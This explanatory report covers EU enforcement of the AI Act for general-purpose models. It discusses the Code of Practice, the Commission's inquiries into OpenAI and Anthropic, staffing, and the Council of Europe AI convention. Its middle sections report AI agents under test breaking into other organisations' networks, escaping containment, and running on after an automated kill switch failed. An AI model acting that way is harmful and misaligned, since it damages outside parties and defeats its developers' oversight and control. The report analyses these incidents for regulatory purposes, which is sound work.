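The days count from when the company learns that its model was involved, and exceptional circumstances can justify a delay. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report, including an analysis of the causes, within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

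Suppose a company learns on 1 March that its AI agent has broken into a retailer's network. Its initial report is due by 6 March, and if it reports that day, an update is due by 3 April. If the company resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on when the company learns of it, so a company that monitors its models badly gets a later deadline. To counter this, the Code requires signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, news coverage and social media. Reporting an incident is also not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies less reason to avoid finding one. Near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, have no deadline of their own, but they can require the company to update its model report.

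### What signing changes

Under its July 2025 guidelines for providers, the European Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to the Code, so they do not have to justify their whole approach from the beginning. The Commission says this reduces signatories' paperwork and gives them more legal certainty. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works towards consistent application of the Code.

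A provider that hasn't signed the Code must show how its own measures comply with the Act. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis comparing those measures with the Code's, and warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, companies that rejected the Code still have to compare their measures with it, even though they are legally bound by the Act and not the Code.

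Signing can also reduce a fine, because the Commission's guidelines treat commitments under the Code as a possible mitigating factor, though they set no fixed reduction. Article 101 does not list breaking the Code as a ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to prove a breach of the Act. But a company that broke the Code after relying on it to show compliance would need other evidence.

### Who signed and who refused

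The Commission's list of September 2026 has 21 companies that signed the whole Code, and xAI, which signed one chapter.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow, Black Forest Labs, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Bria AI, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed only Safety and Security | xAI |
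| Publicly refused | Meta |

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The complaint has some basis on outside evaluation, which Article 55 does not expressly require. xAI objected mainly to the copyright rules, which it called overreach. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency.

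The number of signatures is a poor measure of how many companies follow the safety rules, because many signatories are small firms that probably have no model with systemic risk. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, have not signed.

### Do companies mark their own work?

Critics object that the Code leaves too much to the companies. In November 2026, three non-profit organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made this argument in an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories argue that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about, for example, computing use and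 test results. They also want the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

Criticism of the Code is strongest on risk thresholds, which companies set themselves. Two companies might test how often their models help a beginner through the difficult steps of making a dangerous virus, with one setting its limit at a 20 percent success rate and the other at 50 percent. If a model scored 35 percent, the first company would withhold it and the second would sell it. Both could claim to follow the Code if they justified their limits. The AI Office could reject the second company's reasoning, but it could not point to a number in the Code that the company had exceeded.

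The Code's reporting rules give officials more information, including unredacted frameworks and raw samples of test results, and outside evaluators provide a second source. Still, a company runs most of the tests and writes the account of them. It is also uncertain whether a false statement in a model report would be enough for a fine, because Article 101 refers to false information given in reply to a request. The Commission could avoid this problem by formally requesting the most important facts again, so that a false answer would clearly be punishable.

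Supporters of flexible rules can point out that nobody yet knows the best way to measure these dangers. The Code describes the search for effective methods as an evolving challenge and allows other methods if a company can demonstrate equal or better results. Companies could have had to keep using a compulsory test written in 2025 after researchers had found a better one, and they might also have trained their models to pass it.

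The Act's own 10^25 FLOP threshold supports this argument. In their statement on the final text, the drafters of the safety chapter warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, although lawmakers had meant it to cover only the most advanced. They asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases.

Unsettled science is a good reason to keep fixed numbers out of the Code, but not to let companies choose the limits alone. The AI Office could publish provisional thresholds and revise them as the evidence improves. Uncertainty is a still weaker argument against verification, because officials can check whether a company ran the test it described and reported the score it obtained even when experts disagree about which result is dangerous.

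## The EU inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission first used its powers over general-purpose AI models in August 2026, less than a month after they took effect. By early December it had reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic two rounds of questions, the second about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. It had not accused either company of breaking the AI Act. Lawyers and legislators disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because the companies were still testing the models.

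### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and data sets. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models powered the agents. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, from the Portuguese news site ECO, puts the number of agents at more than 700.

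Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 30 July. A review of more than 141,000 tests had found that three versions of its Claude model entered the systems of three organisations, according to Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice*. The company blamed a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, Irregular, that had left the models with internet access. It said that Claude had never escaped from a test or deliberately tried to. OpenAI's agents did escape their test environment, so a regulator would probably ask OpenAI how strong its barriers are and Anthropic how it supervises its partners.

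### From the first requests to the reported proceedings

The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, or 29 August according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. It did not name the recipients. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen later said they were providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered testing by independent experts, the monitoring of models after release, and security, including whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) explains that the Commission did not send requests to some providers because it had already been in close contact with them.

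The Commission also wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, these companies had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Some press reports combine the two sets of requests. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, an AFP report, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients of over 30 requests on subjects from copyright to cybersecurity. The figure of 30 is therefore a poor guide to how many companies had to answer questions on safety.

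The AI Office's Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission. Five days later, Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the Office had begun to enforce the rules, but she named no companies. On the same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises that report as saying that the two companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office had found them insufficient.

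Virkkunen named both companies herself in November, at a meeting with four journalists in Lisbon. She said the Office had sent the companies specific questions on 6 November, including how many incidents had happened and which were in Europe. The French technology site KultureGeek reports that the Commission also wanted to know how the companies had changed their risk assessments since the summer, and that the replies arrived on 24 November.

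In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced any proceedings at that point.

| | Commission, on the record | Unnamed sources or unattributed reports |
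|---|---|---|
| When it asked the two companies about the incidents | 6 November | October |
| Why the Act could apply | A loss of control during testing can affect the EU market | The incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research |
| What it will do next | Assess the replies | Open formal proceedings in December or January |

Virkkunen's date for the questions is more reliable than the October date, because she gave it herself and described what the questions were about. The October reports may refer to the August requests, which already covered containment in general terms. Some headlines also overstated the facts. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* announced an investigation in October, but the Commission can send a request for information without suspecting anyone of a breach.

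Before the powers took effect, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that called for their early use, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. After four months, the Commission had asked questions promptly but had not taken a position on whether either company broke the law.

### The companies' case

Article 2 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, contains two exemptions for research. Paragraph 6 exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so commercial developers would struggle to rely on it for models they intend to sell. Paragraph 8 is more useful to them because it exempts any research, testing or development before a company places the model on the market or puts the system into service.

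The companies were testing their models when the agents broke into other organisations, so on a plain reading paragraph 8 applies. Bot Mutiny quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also called it a stretch to claim that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

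Recital 25 of the Act's preamble supports him. It extends the exemption to product-oriented research and testing as well as pure science (artificialintelligenceact.eu), so a company cannot lose it merely because it hopes to make money from the model.

A further argument is that the safety duties in Article 55 of the Act do not apply to unreleased models. Those duties bind only providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) points out that Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

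Some politicians who want stricter rules also read the Act this way. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate it, argue that it does not cover research, testing or development and leaves Europeans unprotected, according to AFP's report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* A court would give little weight to what a negotiator says years later, but it is awkward for the Commission that people who want it to act think it lacks the power.

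### The Commission's case

Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks, including those from a model's development. Recital 114 adds that providers should evaluate a model before first placing it on the market. The law firm Freshfields notes that Recitals 114 and 115 together call for risk assessment and cybersecurity throughout the model's lifecycle. If the Act never applied before release, the word "development" in Article 55 would have little effect.

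The Commission's July 2025 guidelines define that lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, the main stage of a model's training, according to PPC Land. This run starts months before release. The companies therefore had a year's notice of how the Commission interpreted the rules, though the Court of Justice is free to reject that interpretation.

The Commission could also point out that paragraph 8 does not protect testing in real-world conditions. Agents that attack live computer systems have reached the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out outside a laboratory to gather data and check that the system meets the rules. An accidental escape does not fit this definition well.

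The companies can accept all of the Act's pre-release requirements and still argue that none of them binds them until they release the model. On this view, Article 55 works like a rule that carmakers must crash-test a car before selling it, which a carmaker would not break by wrecking a prototype it never sold. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, takes a similar view in The New Indian Express. He says that developers must have addressed the safety risks by the time a model reaches the market, and that the recent incidents happened during testing.

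This reading is hard to dismiss because it gives effect to both the exemption and the duties. But it might not protect OpenAI and Anthropic. If either company later released a model involved in an incident, the Commission could examine how the company had handled the risks before the release, including what it had learned from the escape.

### What would bring a test within the Act

An official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, has said on the record that the Act applies from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

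This makes sense as policy, since the rules would then apply when an experiment starts to harm outsiders, but it is not in the Act's text. Article 2 ends the exemption when a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service, and it does not mention escapes. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to effects on the EU market, but it describes the risks a provider must manage, not when the duty begins.

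Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory has firmer support in the text because Article 55 mentions development. The Commission could argue that paragraph 8 exempts testing, but that deciding whether a test is safe to run is a separate management duty. A company would reply that containing a test is part of running it.

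### Facts that could decide the case

The exemption covers only activity before release, so whether it can cover the tests depends on whether the companies were already selling the models in the EU. The companies and the Commission may disagree about what counts as the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, further development by the original provider never creates a new model, whether it happens before or after release.

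Suppose a company releases a model in March, trains it further, and tests the new version in June. In the Commission's view, the company is testing a model already on the market, so the exemption does not apply. If the June version came from a new pre-training run instead, it would be a new model, and the company could rely on the exemption until it released that version. The Commission would therefore need to know how each tested version was trained, which is probably one reason it asked which models were involved.

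Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the companies had placed the models on the EU market. That may not be true of Mythos 5, one of the versions involved, which Anthropic had made available to a limited number of partners, according to Știrile ProTV. Supplying a model to a few customers can count as placing it on the EU market, but only if at least one of them is in the EU. According to Boursorama, the US government had tightly restricted the distribution of Mythos abroad, and the EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months before it could test the model. Anthropic could therefore argue that Mythos 5 was only on the American market.

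The effects in Europe matter most if the Commission relies on its escape theory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the attack also affected customers in the EU. Anthropic did not name its three organisations. If none is European or has European customers who were harmed, the theory would be much weaker against Anthropic than against OpenAI.

The timing also makes fines harder to justify, because both companies disclosed these incidents in July, before the Commission's power to impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026. The duties in Article 55 had applied for almost a year by then, so the Commission could argue that only the penalty was new. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does not allow a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, and the companies could argue that no penalty applied in July. The Commission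 would have a stronger case for fining failures that continued into August, such as a risk assessment that a company had still not corrected.

Later incidents do not raise this problem. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that an automated kill switch failed on 20 September and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. The Commission would still have to show that the Act covered the model.

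Finally, the Commission can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent infringement, so it would need to find out what each company had expected. Both signed the Code of Practice, which requires them to assess the risk of loss of control, so neither could easily claim to have been unaware of the danger. A company that had identified the risk and built reasonable barriers might still show that it was not negligent, even though they failed. Anthropic would have to explain how a misunderstanding with its partner left models connected to the internet during tests of their hacking abilities.

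### Models that a company uses only internally

Developers also use unreleased models for ordinary work, such as writing their own software, which is harder to describe as research or testing. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, argues that the Act can apply to an AI system once a company deploys it, even if only its own staff use it. The Act also covers systems whose output is used in the EU, so it might apply if a developer in California sent its European staff the output of an internal system.

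The argument is weaker for models than for systems. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it applies to providers of general-purpose models only when they place the models on the market. The Commission's exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. A court might not agree, because a model that never leaves the company has not reached a market in the ordinary sense.

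The summer incidents happened during evaluations, so internal use may not matter here. It would matter if staff at OpenAI or Anthropic had already been using the same models for everyday work. The company would then have to explain why a model good enough for that work was still at the testing stage.

### How the Commission learned of the incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the July incidents before making them public, officials said on 31 July (Reuters, in The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The officials left open whether they would follow up more formally. The early contact counts in the companies' favour because the Commission could not yet compel either of them to answer.

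By November this reporting no longer looked sufficient. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO reported that companies, including some besides OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

Events in September support her view. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed containment failures that month, according to Fladgate. On 23 September Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to a government portal for health statistics. The news site Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had acted outside acceptable bounds.

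Most of those tens of thousands probably do not meet the legal definition of a serious incident, which covers only specified kinds of serious harm. A company could therefore report everything the law requires without the Commission learning of a pattern of smaller escapes. A developer that takes three months to discover a break-in may also still meet the Code's reporting deadlines.

Spot checks would find few of these cases. Suppose that three of the 141,000 tests Anthropic reviewed contained a break-in, one for each organisation (the true number may be higher, since several tests could have hit the same target). The chance that an inspector who read 1,000 of them at random would find at least one is

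1 − (1 − 3/141,000)^1,000 ≈ 2.1%

The inspector would need to search the company's complete logs to do much better. The Commission can get them by request only if the company kept them and the request describes them well enough.

Bot Mutiny reports that the Scientific Panel's experts also told Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported. Technology workers can report illegal conduct confidentially through the Commission's whistleblower tool (Fortune, 2026), which could reveal cases that a company knows about and conceals. The tool cannot reveal escapes that nobody inside the company has noticed. To learn of those, the Commission depends on victims, on journalists or on developers who review their own past tests, as Anthropic did in July.

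## Staff, national authorities and trade pressure on EU enforcement

The European Commission can order a dangerous AI model off the EU market, but when it gained that power in August 2026, only about 70 people worked in the two units that enforce the AI Act. National governments must enforce much of the rest of the Act, and many were late in appointing anyone to do it. The US government objects to European technology rules that affect American companies, and it has retaliated against people connected with those rules.

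### Staff and money at the AI Office

In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, with 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists four other units, which work on robotics, innovation policy, health and AI for the public good, so about half the staff work outside compliance and safety.

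Other counts are close to these. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) gives 71 people for the two enforcement units together, and Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. The most recent figure, about 40, comes from a late September New York Times article summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

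The British institute, AISI, is larger but has no power to compel developers. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared the two in autumn 2025, and Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports AISI's newer funding.

| | EU AI Office | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 145 (July 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Specialists | About 40 in the safety unit (September 2026) | About 90 technical staff (August 2025) |
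| Funding | €46.5 million | £100 million at its start, and a further £120 million announced in a UK Budget |

The drafters of the Code of Practice expected its safety chapter to apply to between 5 and 15 companies. If the 38 safety specialists split their time equally among them, there would be about 2.5 to 8 specialists per company. A developer may have far more people working on a single model.

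Pay is one reason the AI Office has struggled to hire. Transformer found advertised, lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The Commission also employs only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance their nationalities, whereas AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts. At least two AI Office staff moved to AISI in 2025.

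Senior posts stayed empty for a long time. The AI safety unit had no head from the Office's creation in June 2024 until the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse in December 2025, according to Bertuzzi's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025). Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, until August 2026.

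The Commission has proposed 38 extra posts, but Soares notes that these depend on the EU's 2027 budget. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) is therefore misleading when it describes the Office as already expanding by 38 people. If the budget funds the posts, the two units will have about 110 staff. The non-profit Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 in the two units.

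With so few staff, the Commission has to choose what to look at first. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that it should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* against focusing only on cyberattacks and loss of control just because those risks make headlines. The Commission's first requests asked about copyright as well as security. It may find it harder to cover both once it has to gather evidence for a formal case.

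### Outside evaluators and informal talks

The Commission can buy some of the expertise it lacks. In May 2025 it invited bids for €9 million of technical help in assessing systemic risks, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The tender had six parts and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cybersecurity, loss of control, harmful manipulation and wider social risks.

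FAR.AI, a research organisation, leads the group that won the contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the group will supply descriptions of how an attack could happen, standard tests for those scenarios and assessments of leading models. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, won the work on social risks.

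The contracts average €1.5 million per part, which is modest for work on models that cost far more to develop. They should still help, because officials can reuse a tested method from one company to the next instead of designing each evaluation from scratch. But officials cannot contract out the decision to open a case or the work of defending it in court, so the shortage of permanent staff remains.

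Informal talks also save staff time. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first choice and says it may use its formal powers if those talks are not enough. This way, a company can correct a weak test within weeks, without a legal dispute. But outsiders cannot see what the officials asked for or accepted, and a company that expects more talks has less reason to hurry.

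### What national authorities enforce

National authorities supervise most products that contain AI, but not general-purpose models. For these products, they enforce the bans on certain uses of AI, such as unfair scoring that threatens people's rights, and the rules that require chatbots and deepfakes to be identified as AI. The AI Office supervises some products, mainly those whose maker also developed the underlying model. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers systems used by the EU's own institutions, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

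National authorities will also enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. When a company builds such a product on another firm's model, a national authority oversees the company and the AI Office oversees the model's developer. If a fault in the model makes the product discriminate, the two authorities will need to work together.

Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to designate its authorities and name a single contact point. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of a contact point, according to a parliamentary briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). That figure is now out of date. Even then it was an imperfect measure of readiness, since a country can appoint an authority before notifying the Commission, and a notified contact point may have no inspectors. In August 2026 the Commission still said that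 effective enforcement would depend on member states designating and funding their authorities properly.

Since the March count, Ireland's law has come into force, on 31 July 2026, almost a year after the deadline. Mondaq's *Ireland's New AI Enforcement Framework* explains that the law creates a central office but leaves supervision to existing regulators, such as the Central Bank for financial services. The regulators' officers can inspect premises without warning, take products apart to see how they work and seize those that appear unsafe. Germany has also put its Federal Network Agency in charge, with a separate authority for banks and insurers, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

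The EU's General Data Protection Regulation relies on national authorities to enforce it, and Lawfare reports that critics accuse some of them of being inconsistent and under-resourced. Under the AI Act, the Commission itself enforces the rules for general-purpose models, which avoids this problem.

### The delay of the high-risk rules

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 gave national authorities and companies more time by delaying the rules for high-risk systems. Rules for standalone systems, due to apply in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for systems built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys, will apply from 2 August 2028.

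The arguments for the delay are mainly practical. Without it, companies would have had to comply before the technical standards explaining how were ready, and many countries had nobody to supervise those companies. The European Parliament's summary also presents the Omnibus as a way to cut costs and duplication, for example by letting machinery makers follow only their own sector's safety rules. The delay does not change the duties of general-purpose model providers or the Commission's powers over them.

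During the negotiations, critics quoted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* warned that the proposed changes would create inconsistent rules and gaps in protection, and would help foreign companies more than European ones. They objected mainly to treating some sectors differently, but postponing the rules also has drawbacks. Someone unfairly rejected by hiring software in early 2027 cannot rely on the AI Act's high-risk rules, though other laws, such as those on discrimination, still apply. Companies that prepared for the original deadline spent money earlier than their rivals and may doubt the next deadline.

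Waiting for standards was reasonable because an authority would struggle to fine a company for missing an undefined requirement. That reason will not justify another delay if governments use the time badly. Legislators can also move quickly when they agree. The Omnibus banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after the package became law.

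### The X case and American pressure

The Digital Services Act is the best available guide to how long an AI Act case could take. The Commission enforces that law directly against the largest online platforms, many of them American. Their duties began in August 2023, and on 18 December 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, Elon Musk's social network. Almost two years later, on 5 December 2025, it fined X €120 million for misleading users about its paid verification badges, keeping an inadequate public record of advertisements and restricting researchers' access to data. Other parts of the case, including one on illegal content, remained open.

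The decision therefore took almost two years. If the Commission opened proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in January 2027 and moved at the same speed, it would impose a fine around the end of 2028, by which time the companies would probably have replaced the models involved. The AI Office has fewer people than the Digital Services Act team had, and according to Lawfare, that team could also draw on years of experience in competition cases. But Lawfare also reports that companies reacted to the platform cases well before any fine, once the Commission asked for information and published preliminary findings.

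Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, quickly called the fine an attack on American technology platforms. On 16 December 2025 the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies if the EU kept enforcing such rules against American ones. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law.

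The Commission nevertheless opened another investigation into X in January 2026. It did so after sexual images manipulated by X's AI tool, Grok, had spread, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In July the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies' power over their markets. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. On 2 December the Commission sent Google, Apple and Meta new requests under the Digital Services Act about apps that undress people in photographs (The Brussels Times, 2026).

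American pressure has not stopped the Commission from acting against American companies, though it may have affected the size or timing of decisions in ways that outsiders cannot see. Claims about its effect on the AI Act are still mostly predictions. Bloomberg wrote that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions with Washington. According to Dagens PS, Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, fears that the Trump administration will treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests.

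The evidence that the Office lacks resources is stronger. According to Uuk, The New York Times conducted more than 20 interviews and found that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement. The same article found that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, partly because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm. Their hesitation concerns new rules, and Virkkunen has said that the EU will keep enforcing the existing ones.

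The Democrats' victory in both houses of Congress in November 2026 has raised hopes in Brussels of easier talks with Washington, according to Uuk. But the victory may do little to protect the Commission from retaliation, because the administration still controls visas and can impose many trade measures without Congress.

### Companies outside Europe

The AI Act can apply to a provider with no office in the EU, but the Commission may be unable to collect a fine from a company with no staff, property or bank accounts there. A company willing to ignore a fine might also ignore its duty to appoint a representative in the EU.

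The case of Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, shows how difficult it can be to enforce EU law against foreign companies. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024 for building a database of faces from photographs on the internet, after French, Italian and Greek authorities had each fined it €20 million. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that European data protection law did not apply to it.

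The threat of exclusion from the market works better against a company that wants European customers. The Commission can also put indirect pressure on a developer outside the EU, because European firms that build products on its model must obey the law themselves and may drop the model if the developer won't give them the documentation they need. This pressure is weaker if the model's weights are free to download, since European users can run it without further help from the developer.

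A company can also avoid most of the duties by keeping a model out of the EU. Meta did something similar in September 2024, when its licence for the image-processing Llama 3.2 models excluded people and companies based in the EU. Meta had earlier blamed unpredictable European regulation, and the dispute at the time was mainly about data protection. The licence still let Europeans use finished products containing those models, so the exclusion affected developers more than the public.

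If a provider withholds a model from the EU completely, the Commission loses its clearest legal basis for demanding information about it. Criminals elsewhere could still use the model to attack European computer networks, while European defenders might not be able to use it to find their own weak points. Anthropic's Mythos model raised this concern in 2026, although US export restrictions, not EU law, limited its distribution. The main political groups in the European Parliament responded by calling for investment in European alternatives, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*.

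For most large developers, though, leaving would cost more than staying. Suppose a company makes 20 percent of its worldwide sales in the EU and keeps 15 percent of those sales as profit. Its European profit is then 3 percent of its worldwide sales, the same as the maximum fine. Even that fine would cost it only one year's European profit, whereas it would lose that profit every year if it left. A small developer with few European customers might decide differently, because the maximum fine is never below €15 million.

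A large company is therefore more likely to delay a release in Europe, or remove a feature there, than to leave altogether. It can also use the threat of leaving to bargain. If European hospitals, banks and software firms come to depend on a model, an order to withdraw it would hurt them as well as its developer, so the Commission would have to be very sure of its case before issuing one.

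## The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI would legally bind the states that join it, but it provides for no fines, trade measures or other penalties. By late October 2026 it had not entered into force.

Ten states founded the Council of Europe in 1949 to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it now has 46 members. All 27 EU countries belong to it, as do the UK, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine, but it is not part of the EU. Unlike the EU, which can pass laws that bind companies directly, the Council of Europe drafts treaties that each state can choose to join. The best known of these treaties is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies.

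Work on the AI treaty began in 2019. The Council of Europe's member states negotiated it with the EU and eleven other states, including the US, Canada and Japan. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). In a summary, the Council of Europe calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

### What the parties must do

Parties must take measures to ensure that activities throughout an AI system's life, from design to retirement, are consistent with their existing human rights obligations. They must also try to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions or the independence of the courts. Other articles cover principles such as equality, privacy, transparency and reliability.

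Article 16, on risk management, comes closest to a safety law. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use and after significant changes. Each party must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses it considers incompatible with those values. The treaty does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, and it sets no threshold for computing power. It could still cover a model that endangered people's lives, because human rights include the right to life.

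The explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) is a guide to the treaty's meaning but not an authoritative interpretation. According to the report, the recurring phrase "adopt or maintain" measures lets states rely on existing laws, and states may also use non-binding guidance or industry self-regulation agreements. The treaty therefore combines high obligation with low precision on the scale that Abbott and colleagues use for international rules. The low precision would make it hard for another government to name a specific test that a party had failed to require.

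North Macedonia's justice minister, Igor Filkov, welcomed this freedom when his country signed the convention in May 2026, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. He said that being able to fit measures to each country's legal system was essential to carrying them out effectively. A stricter text would probably have attracted fewer signatures.

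### Companies, security and research

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time.

The explanatory report accepts voluntary measures under the second option. A government could therefore rely on companies' safety pledges and claim to comply. Other parties could object that pledges do not address a risk if companies ignore them, but the treaty has no test for settling the dispute. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had asked for a treaty addressed to everyone involved in AI. It warmly welcomed the finished draft, even though private developers' duties depend heavily on each government's choice.

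A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law. The treaty does not apply to national defence at all, but it does cover ordinary police work. If a company sells the same model to banks and to an intelligence agency, the exemption applies only to the security use.

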